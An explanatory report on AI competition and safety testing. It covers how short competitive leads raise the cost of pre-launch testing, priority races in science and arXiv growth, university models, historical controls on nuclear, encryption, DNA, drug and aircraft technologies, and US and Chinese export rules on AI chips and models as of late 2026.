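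Moonshot's K3 had caught up in ability, but within days of its release the company stopped accepting new subscriptions because it did not have enough computing power to serve everyone who wanted the model.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on July 24, eight days after K3, and it went to the top of the Artificial Analysis index. Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash at around the same time. No public evidence confirms some commentators' speculation that American companies hold finished models in reserve to answer a rival. Anthropic must have trained Opus 5 before K3 appeared, but the launch also came at about the usual interval for the Opus line.

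### What four weeks of testing cost when the lead is short

In a hypothetical case, a new model earns its developer $200 million a month more than it would if a rival sold an equally good one. This premium ends when a rival catches up. The model cost $600 million to develop, and the rival will be ready on a fixed date, either 12 or 4 months from now. The developer can launch today or spend four more weeks on testing, treated as one month in the table.

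| | 12-month lead | 4-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Premium income, launching today | $2,400 million | $800 million |
| Premium income, after four weeks of testing | $2,200 million | $600 million |
| Share of premium income lost | 8% | 25% |
| Left after development costs, launching today | $1,800 million | $200 million |
| Left after development costs, with testing | $1,600 million | nothing |

The extra testing costs $200 million in both cases, so a company that had plenty of cash and cared only about profit would make the same decision with either lead. But with a 4-month lead, the testing uses up everything the model would have earned beyond its development cost, and the company may need that money for the next training run. Its managers will find four weeks of extra testing much harder to justify. In formal models of an AI race, a smaller lead also tends to reduce caution.

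The result changes if the rival cannot start copying until the model is on sale, as with distillation. Testing then delays the premium period by four weeks without shortening it. The developer gets its money later and runs some risk that another company launches first, but it does not lose a quarter of its premium income. A rival's own research therefore makes testing before launch more expensive, while distillation mostly reduces what the developer earns afterwards, though a rival may use both.

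### Where catching up is still expensive

A follower may be able to train a model that matches last year's best for a few million dollars, but it also has to get the chips. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while the computing used in frontier training runs grows by a factor of five. Leaders can therefore keep up their pace only by using a growing share of the supply or running their chips for longer.

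The fast memory built into AI chips made up 63% of their component costs by May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A follower can't make that memory cheaper with a clever training method. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they have far less income to bid for the same parts.

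Serving customers can require far more computing than matching an old model does. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. New capacity arrives slowly because a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build and costs $38 billion up front. A developer that releases its model's weights can let other companies serve the model. One such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. But the hosting company then deals with the customers and may keep most of what they pay.

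Leaders also have data that nobody else can download. Google has its index of the web and YouTube, and Anthropic has records of how businesses use Claude. A follower may recover some of this data's value through distillation, though Taboga considers it an open question how much. A follower needs customers, and the chips to serve them, to collect its own usage records. Moonshot, for example, was turning new subscribers away just when its model was most in demand.

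## Competition in university research

Companies trying to catch up also learn from university researchers, who compete for priority, the credit for publishing a finding first. Priority helps them win jobs, grants and prizes. They fear being "scooped", or having a rival publish the same result first.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured how much credit scientists lose when another team publishes first. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules, to find 1,611 races in which teams had finished work on the same molecule before either result was public. The losing papers received 21% fewer citations than the winning ones. If the winner gets 100 citations, the loser gets 79, or 44% of their combined total, so the second team still receives substantial credit.

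The 822 scientists whom Hill and Stein surveyed put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%, when it was about 3%. They also expected to lose 59% of their citations if it happened. Multiplying the chance of being scooped by the share of citations lost gives an expected loss of 16% by the scientists' estimates and 0.6% in the data. Fear of rivals may therefore make researchers hurry far more than the rewards justify.

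AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, which have fixed deadlines. The three largest in machine learning, ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR, usually stop taking papers in January, May and September. A team that misses one deadline waits about four months for the next, so the deadline often determines when the experiments end. Most teams also post a preprint, a paper made public before reviewers have judged it, usually on the free server arXiv. This immediately establishes the team's claim to have been first, and it gives companies the method months before the review is over. In structural biology, by contrast, 80% of the scientists surveyed rarely or never shared their findings before journal publication.

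### From a preprint to a paid service

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from Stanford University, shows how quickly a company can use a preprint. In early 2023, the standard way to train a chatbot on people's preferences began with people comparing pairs of answers. Engineers used these comparisons to train a second model to predict which answer a person would prefer. They then used reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to score well with the second model.

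DPO needs neither the second model nor the reinforcement learning. It trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, by raising this quantity:

β × [ln(new ÷ old chance of the preferred answer) − ln(new ÷ old chance of the rejected answer)]

"Old" refers to the chatbot before this training, and β controls how far the new version may differ from it. If the chatbot becomes twice as likely to give the preferred answer and half as likely to give the rejected one, the part in brackets rises from 0 to about 1.4. A company using DPO has one fewer model to build and a simpler training run to manage.

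The Stanford team posted its preprint on May 29, 2023, twelve days after the NeurIPS deadline. On December 11, the day after the conference opened and 28 weeks after the preprint, the French start-up Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B. Mistral had trained the chat version with DPO and offered it through a paid API, then in beta. Meta used DPO in Llama 3 in April 2024, and that December OpenAI offered the method to customers who wanted to adapt its models.

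Mistral could have used the older method instead, so nobody outside the company knows how much time DPO saved. But if its engineers had first heard of DPO at the conference, they could not have used it in that model.

Other methods spread more slowly. RMSNorm, a way to keep the numbers inside a model within a stable range with less computation, appeared in a preprint in October 2019. DeepMind used it in a research model in late 2021, and Meta used it in LLaMA in 2023. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from a university in Abu Dhabi, describes it as the default in a range of frontier models. After a method is published, companies still have to notice it and test whether it works at their scale.

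### What racing does to the quality of research

The best causal evidence on speed and quality in science also comes from the Protein Data Bank. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied the first structure deposited for each of 20,434 proteins. The archive records how detailed the experimental data are and how well the proposed structure fits them, which gives a fairly objective measure of quality.

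Scientists compete hardest over proteins that are likely to attract attention. Hill and Stein estimated each protein's potential by predicting its paper's citations from facts known beforehand, such as the organism it came from and how many papers had already discussed it. Proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th. Scientists finished work on them more than two months sooner, and the quality of that work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

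Important proteins might simply be harder to work on. To separate difficulty from competition, Hill and Stein studied structural-genomics groups, which are publicly funded to map a wide variety of proteins. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they have less reason to race. If difficulty alone lowered quality, the quality of their work should drop as much on important proteins as other researchers' does. The table, calculated from the study's estimates, shows how results change from a low-potential protein to a high-potential one.

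| | Structural-genomics groups | Other scientists | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to complete | 1.8 months longer | 2.5 months shorter | 4.3 months shorter |
| Quality, in standard deviations | −0.26 | −0.65 | −0.39 |

Hill and Stein attribute the last column to competition. The time saved is about 20% of the time a typical low-potential structure takes. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, but they usually had to repeat the experiment, and the first improvement took 3.1 years on average. This repeated work has cost an estimated $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971.

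The method assumes that important proteins are harder to work on by the same amount for both groups. That may not be exactly true, because the structural-genomics groups chose smaller and simpler proteins. But if those groups also cared somewhat about being first, the estimate is too low.

A survey experiment supports the result without relying on that comparison. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and told a random subset that a rival was probably doing the same work. Those scientists expected to finish in 11 months instead of 17, and their score for planned quality checks was 3.4% lower. Results were mostly similar in a larger survey of other sciences, but fewer than a tenth of the people contacted replied, and the survey did not cover computer science.

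Hill and Stein expect the same effect in other fields where researchers agree on which projects are promising, losing carries a serious penalty, and less time means worse work. AI meets the first condition fairly well, since everyone watches the same benchmarks. Whether it meets the third depends on the task. A research team can add an experiment to its preprint a week later, and a company can tighten a filter after launch, but a badly planned pretraining run has to be restarted, as does work on a protein structure based on a poor crystal.

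AI also has no archive that scores how carefully each project was done, so the study would be hard to repeat in that field. And companies face penalties that scientists don't, such as angry customers. The study is good evidence that competition makes skilled people finish sooner and do worse work, but its figures can't be used to estimate how much testing an AI company will skip.

### Why arXiv receives so many papers

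The number of papers is much weaker evidence of racing. Monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026 (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators. On October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap.

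Submissions rose again in October, to 42,152 (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026). This was 4% more than in September, which had the same number of weekdays. One reason may be that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to every author. The blogger telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would get round it by taking turns to submit. The total might still have been higher without the limit, and one month is too short to tell.

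Competition for credit probably did not cause the sudden acceleration in submissions. They grew about 10% a year from 2016 to 2024 and about 40% a year after that. The rewards for publishing stayed much the same, while AI tools became far better at writing papers. Boboris also reports a sharp rise in submissions per author, which an influx of new researchers alone could not explain. Competition probably does help explain why researchers used the time AI saved them to submit more papers instead of improving the ones they had.

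Some of the extra papers have substance. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the limit, argues that AI tools and laboratory automation have made research faster, so a scientist can now go from a question to a result in days. Submissions in arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, and some of that growth must reflect how many people now work on AI. Reviews and opinion papers are the easiest kind to produce with a chatbot because they need no experiments, and arXiv had already stopped accepting them in computer science unless they had passed peer review.

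Separating the causes properly would require looking at what the papers contain. If the main cause is that papers have become easier to write, the growth should be largest in papers with few new experiments. If researchers are racing more, teams should be doing shorter projects and posting similar results within days of one another.

### Universities as rivals and suppliers

University teams have sometimes seemed close to matching commercial models at little cost. In March 2023, a Stanford team spent less than $600 to build Alpaca, a chatbot that gave answers much like those of an OpenAI model. The team trained Meta's smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples written by the OpenAI model, an early case of distillation. They took down the public demonstration within days, citing hosting costs and the limits of their content filters. Later that month, students at Berkeley and other universities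 released Vicuna, which cost about $300 to train on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared.

Two months later, another Berkeley group found that such copies were much better at imitating ChatGPT's style than its knowledge. Human raters often liked the answers, but the copies closed little of the gap with ChatGPT on tests of facts and reasoning. The low prices also left out the millions that companies had spent on the original models. The low cost of s1, a reasoning model from Stanford and the University of Washington in early 2025, left out such spending too. The model needed only 1,000 examples and 26 minutes of training on 16 chips, because Alibaba had already trained the open-weight model it was built on and Google's model had supplied the reasoning in the examples.

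None of these replications became a serious commercial rival, but the Vicuna team went on to build Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Developers began quoting their Arena rankings when they launched models, and in 2025 the project became a company with $100 million from investors. Universities have thus supplied AI companies with some of the rankings they compete on, as well as with methods.

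K2 Horizon is a much more serious university attempt to build models. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released six K2 Horizon models on September 3, 2026, the same day as GPT-6 Astra. The largest has 375 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion of them for each token. It scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, 30 points more than its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). It beat GPT-5.6 Terra, which ranks below GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test of using software tools, but it was weaker on expert-level science.

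The university planned to publish everything another team would need to repeat the work, including data, code and hundreds of intermediate model versions. The day after the launch, Cornelißen (2026) noted in *K2 Horizon* that the training data were still missing. By November the university had published 21.6 terabytes of them. It may have released the models before the data because it was in a hurry, but preparing files of that size also takes time.

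K2 Horizon also depends on companies' research. *K2-Horizon* explains that three of the models use the dimensions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and that the two most complex follow a design DeepSeek published. All six are Transformers, which Google researchers introduced in 2017.

### Fewer people, fewer chips and less to read

Universities train many of the researchers companies hire. In 2011, about 41% of new AI PhDs from American and Canadian universities went to companies, and about the same share took academic jobs. By 2022, 71% went to companies and 20% to academia, according to Stanford's AI Index. On the DPO team, for example, Eric Mitchell, one of the lead authors, joined OpenAI, and two of the professors, Chelsea Finn and Stefano Ermon, helped found AI start-ups. A company that hires such people gets their unpublished ideas and practical knowledge as well as their papers.

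Researchers who stay at universities have far less computing power than those at companies. In a 2024 survey of 50 academics at 35 institutions, led by Apoorv Khandelwal of Brown University, two thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power at three out of five or lower. Even the unusually well-funded university that developed K2 Horizon is far behind the companies. Training its largest K2 Horizon model, excluding the final stages, took about 2.4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, by the usual estimate of six per active parameter for each token. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, a 2023 model, is about nine times as high. The AI Index credited companies with nearly 90% of notable new models in 2024, up from 60% the year before.

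Companies have also become less willing to publish. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and the sources of its training data. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 gave neither, citing competition and safety. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. These companies chose secrecy themselves, whereas governments once imposed it on nuclear and encryption research. Secrecy protects the companies' leads for a while, but academics can only guess how the models they study were built.

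Universities therefore have little direct influence on when the leading companies release models. They rarely threaten to take a leader's customers, and there is no sign that any company changed a launch date because of K2 Horizon. They have more influence on smaller companies and developers of open-weight models, which can use a published method within months. The leaders also benefit, mostly by hiring from universities. If the leaders keep publishing less, universities and the Chinese developers that still describe their methods will supply a larger share of the research that others can learn from. Academics will still have trouble testing their ideas at the scale of a frontier model.

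## How nuclear, encryption and other earlier technologies were restricted

The leading AI companies publish less than they used to, though no government requires this. Governments did restrict who could learn about, build or sell some earlier technologies. Controls on knowledge limit who may learn or publish a method. Controls on materials or equipment limit who can get what the method needs, such as enriched uranium or fast chips. Controls on market entry let people learn and build, but not sell the result until a regulator approves it.

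Controls that impose secrecy or create shortages slow the whole project, including work that outsiders never see. An approval requirement delays only the launch, but it removes much of the reward for skipping tests.

| Technology | Knowledge | Materials or equipment | Market entry | Time before wider use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Secret by US law from 1946 | Tight control of fissile material | No private reactors in the US until 1954 | 4 years until a second country had a bomb; 8 years until US companies could own reactors |
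| Encryption | Secret until the 1970s, then public | Almost none | Free sale in the US; export limits until 2000 | About 10 years for ordinary customers abroad |
| Recombinant DNA | Open | Laboratory safety rules | Approval for drugs made with it | 7 months for most of the paused experiments |
| Drugs | Mostly open | Mostly open | Approval before sale | Years of trials, then about a year of review |
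| Aircraft | Mostly open | Mostly open | Certification before use | 8 years for the Boeing 787, alongside its development |
| Personal computers and the internet | Open | Mostly open | Open | Very little |
| AI in December 2026 | Methods widely published; weights easy to copy | Advanced chips partly controlled | Mostly open | Up to 30 days of voluntary US government vetting |

The last column reflects other factors as well as the controls. Boeing, for example, would have needed several years to develop the 787 even without a regulator.

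### Nuclear weapons and power

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act a year later. The Act created a category called restricted data, which covered the design of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion) and the use of that material for power. This information was secret unless the new Atomic Energy Commission released it. The rule applied even to ideas a private scientist had at home, so lawyers call the information "born secret". Anyone who passed it on to harm the country could face the death penalty.

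The American monopoly lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Spies had helped the Soviet project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who passed on the design before the Act existed. The Act ended American help to Britain, which tested its own bomb in 1952. No law could hide from either country that a bomb would work, because they already knew it from Hiroshima.

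From 1964 to 1967, the American government's Livermore weapons laboratory tested how much secrecy protected nuclear weapon designs. It had a few young physicists with no weapons experience design a bomb from public sources, and experts judged the result workable. In 1979, the government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, which the writer had based on unclassified documents and interviews. Six months later, a newspaper printed similar information, and the government dropped the case.

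The young physicists had a bomb design but no plutonium. More than 80% of the Manhattan Project's money went to the sites that made fissile material, and only about 4% to the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bombs. Such plants are expensive and hard to hide. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) explains that inspectors also have fairly clear signs to look for. Power stations need neither bomb-grade uranium nor plutonium extracted from their used fuel, so a country that starts producing either attracts suspicion.

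The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected civilian nuclear plants since the late 1950s, and the main nuclear exporting countries have coordinated what they will sell since the 1970s. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the following decade, but only nine have them today. Control of materials is probably a large part of the reason, though many countries that could have built a bomb relied on American protection instead or did not want one.

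At first, companies had no nuclear market to compete in. American law barred them from owning reactors until 1954 and nuclear fuel until 1964. The first full-scale nuclear power station in the United States opened in December 1957.

### Encryption

American and British intelligence agencies did most of the advanced research on encryption until the 1970s and classified it. In 1973, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British agency GCHQ, found a way for people who had never met to exchange secret messages over an open line. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) discovered the same method independently in 1977 and published it as RSA, so secrecy kept it from the public for only four years. The method was already famous when GCHQ disclosed Cocks's work in 1997.

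The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to regain control of encryption research. In 1977, one of its employees warned an engineering society that publishing this research might break arms export law. The following year, the government put secrecy orders on two patent applications but lifted them within months. Academics needed no rare material for their research, only mathematics and an ordinary computer, and many refused to stop. The NSA obtained only a voluntary arrangement to read some papers before publication.

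The US government's export rules, which classed encryption as a munition, lasted longer. Americans could buy strong products at home, but from 1992 a company could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that tried about 90 billion keys a second and found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. At that speed, it could try every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds, but trying every 128-bit key would have taken far longer than the age of the universe.

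Competition helped end the limits on encryption exports. American software companies complained that they had to sell foreigners a version with weak encryption while rivals abroad sold strong encryption. Programmers also got around the rules. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread overseas soon after its release in 1991, and prosecutors investigated him for three years without bringing charges. Supporters later exported its code legally as a printed book, which volunteers abroad scanned into a computer. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program, and a federal court ruled that such code was protected speech.

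The US government moved commercial encryption to lighter export rules in 1996. From January 2000, it let companies export most retail encryption products after a single review. Home computers became fast enough to run RSA comfortably only around 1990, so the export rules kept strong encryption from ordinary customers abroad for about ten years.

### Recombinant DNA

Biologists themselves restricted research on recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. Some researchers worried that a modified bacterium might escape and spread disease. In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as those that put genes from animal viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

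About 150 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and replaced most of the pause with precautions matched to each experiment's risk. Riskier experiments required a more secure laboratory and bacteria too weak to survive outside it. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these ideas into binding conditions for its grants in June 1976.

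The pause was short and covered only a few kinds of experiment. The field was small, its leaders had signed the letter, and hardly anyone had a product to sell. But the company Genentech started in April 1976, and within two years it was competing with university teams at Harvard and the University of California, San Francisco, to make human insulin in bacteria. In early 1977, the San Francisco team used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the resulting material and repeated the work.

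Genentech and its partners built the insulin gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells. This avoided the strictest rules, and in 1978 they beat their competitors to producing human insulin in bacteria. Regulators did not approve the insulin for sale until October 1982. By then the NIH had relaxed many of its precautions because the feared outbreaks had not happened. The scientists involved in Asilomar agreed to pause before the commercial race began, which matters if Asilomar is used as a model for AI.

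### Drugs and aircraft

A drug company usually has to disclose its compound to get a patent, so competitors know what it is long before they may copy it. The government restricts the drug's sale instead. American companies have had to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug since 1938, after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. Since 1962 they have also had to show that the drug works. Trials in people typically take six to eight years, and the FDA then aims to decide on most new drugs within about a year.

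Similarly, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new airliner's design, the factory's production system and each finished aircraft before an airline can carry passengers in it. Boeing applied for approval of the 787 in 2003 and received it in 2011. Much of that time went into designing and building the aircraft, and production problems caused some of the delay.

Both systems have lasted for decades, partly because illegal sales are hard to hide. A company cannot build a large business on an unapproved airliner, because airlines won't buy it and insurers won't cover it. A company that has paid for years of tests also has a strong reason to report a rival that skipped them. Regulators can also use tests that most experts accept. A drug has to do better than a placebo in a controlled trial, and passengers have to be able to leave a full airliner within 90 seconds using half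 the exits. Regulators still depend on companies' honesty, and the FAA leaves much of the checking to manufacturers' staff, a practice that drew heavy criticism after the 737 MAX crashes.

A similar system for AI would need tests that show whether a model is safe, and experts do not yet agree on any. It would also have to handle frequent releases. At their 2026 pace, OpenAI and Anthropic would launch about 19 major models in the year a regulator took to review the first. A regulator could approve a family of models and limit how much each update may change. Otherwise, the companies would have to release much less often.

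### Whether chips can play the part of uranium

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no input that its holders can keep from others as easily as fissile material. Nuclear exporters could act as a cartel because buyers had no other suppliers. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a trained model, and companies earn money by making their models widely available. According to the article, chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, but smuggling, Chinese manufacturing and more efficient methods will weaken any control on them. On this view, export controls give a country some time, which it has to decide how to use.

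Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) had made the opposite case a year earlier in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They rated chips high on excludability and algorithms low. Officials can count chips, and a data centre with thousands of them uses enough power to be noticeable. The supply chain is also concentrated in a few companies. In 2020, the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the market for manufacturing other companies' most advanced chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, using technology that took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Nvidia designed over 90% of the graphics chips in data centres.

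The two sides agree on most of these facts and disagree mainly about how long the advantage lasts. Withholding chips can probably slow a rival down, but for less time than withholding plutonium would.

One difference is that the amount a developer needs keeps falling. The bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the US Department of Energy has since disclosed that 4 kilograms can be enough. That is a reduction of a third over several decades. The computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every year, by Epoch AI's best guess. If controls leave a developer with 1/k of the computing it would otherwise have, and the computing needed falls by a factor of a each year, the controls delay that developer by

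ln k ÷ ln a years

Halving a developer's computing power (k = 2) therefore delays it by less than four months if a is 10, and by between seven and eight months if a is only 3. If a is 3, cutting its computing power to a tenth delays it by 25 months. The formula assumes that the developer benefits from new methods as quickly as before, but a shortage of chips would also limit the experiments it could run.

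Customers can also use a chip without possessing it. A Chinese company can train a model over the internet on chips in Malaysia, whereas a bomb maker must physically have the plutonium.

Controlling chips also does much less once a model exists, because a company needs a huge number of chips to train a frontier model but far fewer to run a single copy. Sastry and colleagues therefore want governments to supervise development as well as use. They also warn that controls on computing would miss small, specialised models that can do serious harm.

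### American chip controls in December 2026

American export rules for AI have changed direction several times. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues export licences, dates the first broad controls on advanced AI chips to October 7, 2022, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration chose not to enforce the framework. In May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they still needed licences to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even for use elsewhere.

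The administration had already loosened the rules for some sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets officials consider exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, rather than refusing them by default, as before. The seller must show that the exports will not delay orders from American customers. It may ship at most half as many units of a product to China as it ships to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export.

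US officials approved 879,000 AI chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of more than 3.4 million that sellers had asked to ship, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Far fewer seem to have arrived. A Commerce Department official told Congress in July that there had been very few shipments. Reuters later learned that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the chip to China.

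Chinese companies could rent restricted chips in other countries. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reported that officials suspected Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, of selling such access. A new Commerce Department rule issued in November requires data centres and exporters to check who ultimately owns their customers, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Sellers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on.

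The rule limits how much computing a foreign data centre can provide to companies from China and other listed countries. The cap is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800 by Nvidia's published figures, so the cap allows roughly 760 of them, compared with the more than 100,000 chips behind GPT-6 Astra. Data centres that link their computers share a single cap, so a customer cannot avoid it by splitting a training run between them. Existing operators have until mid-February 2027 to get licences, and officials can approve more computing.

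Congress may tighten chip controls further. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported adding stricter controls to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). One measure would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Nvidia's standard Blackwell chip already exceeds the limit for case-by-case review, so the measure would mainly stop the administration from making exceptions. It had not become law by December 5.

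The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, but nobody knows by how much. In November, American senators cited estimates that China's best models were six to nine months behind. Some of that gap may come from differences in money, data or research skill.

### Secret races and open ones

Restrictions on a technology do not necessarily slow the people allowed to develop it. President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test. The United States tested a full-scale design in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable one in 1955. That gap was about a year shorter than the gap between the two countries' first atomic tests, although both governments guarded their work closely.

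Secrecy sometimes made the arms race worse. In the late 1950s, many American officials and politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rapidly built more of its own. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a few. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, teams take fewer risks when they know less about one another. The model doesn't cover cases like this one, because its teams never hold false beliefs about their rivals.

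Nuclear technology reached the market slowly because of government control as well as secrecy. Governments were the only buyers of bombs, and they controlled reactor fuel and decided who could run a reactor. A company could not win customers by launching a reactor a month before its rival, although governments could still race each other for military advantage.

Companies in unrestricted markets have rushed to release competing products before. IBM launched its personal computer in August 1981, using parts that anyone could buy and publishing much of the technical detail. Compaq was selling a compatible machine by early 1983. Microsoft released version 3 of its web browser on August 13, 1996, and Netscape released version 3 of its browser six days later. Both companies had launched their first commercial browsers less than two years earlier. The crowded launches of September 2026 seem much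 less unusual when compared with the browser market than with nuclear power.

The best comparison for AI depends on the question. Personal computers and browsers are better for predicting how AI companies will behave, because their makers also sold products that rivals could imitate and customers could replace. Nuclear weapons and drugs are more useful for asking how much caution the public should demand if AI could help someone attack a power grid or make a weapon. Klyman and Piliero think no single analogy is adequate. They point out that the same model can help a chemist find a medicine and a terrorist make a poison, so inspectors would have no line as clear as the one between a power reactor and a bomb programme.

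Controls often came after people had been harmed. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act after Hiroshima, and the strictest drug laws followed deaths and birth defects. At Asilomar, by contrast, biologists acted on a danger that had not yet hurt anyone. AI has not caused deaths on that scale, which may be part of the reason companies can still release most models without approval.

### New restrictions on AI models

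Some AI companies have begun to limit the release of their own products. Anthropic did so in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model skilled at hacking. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI judged that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

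The restriction gave defenders about two months before the public launch of Claude Fable 5, which was probably too little time for most repairs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that by November, the security company VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. At that rate, a much longer delay would still have left most of the flaws open.

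Anthropic could not have extended the protection indefinitely by waiting, because open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by only months and their developers can publish without Anthropic's permission. A company that restricts its own model can delay a danger only until others catch up. A longer delay requires a rule that also covers its competitors.

Some of the strongest models may now never reach customers. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), Axios reported that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would end the rush to launch those models, but companies would still rush to build them because they can use an unreleased model to develop its successor, much as nuclear governments improved weapons that nobody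 could buy. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or an API. The draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

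The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable, so the draft may change little at first. But officials could refuse to license an open-weight release. Developers in other countries would then lose some of the models they build on, and the leading American companies would face less competition from cheap alternatives. Models that people had already downloaded would remain in use, as PGP did.

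## What shorter schedules do to safety testing

Most AI models don't need a regulator's approval, so the developer usually decides how long to test one before launch. If the developer shortens the schedule, running tests on more chips can make up for only part of the lost time.

### What happens during a testing period

Testers first need tests that are hard enough for the new model. For a set of questions about laboratory mistakes, OpenAI had scientists with PhDs write down 52 procedures from their own work and three questions about each. Other experts reviewed the questions, and 12 scientists answered them to provide a human baseline for GPT-6 Astra's score. More chips would have sped up very little of this work.

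Tests of a model's hacking ability may need unpublished software flaws, because a model can reproduce published ones from its training data. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said his company would have to bid for such flaws against the Russian and North Korean governments.

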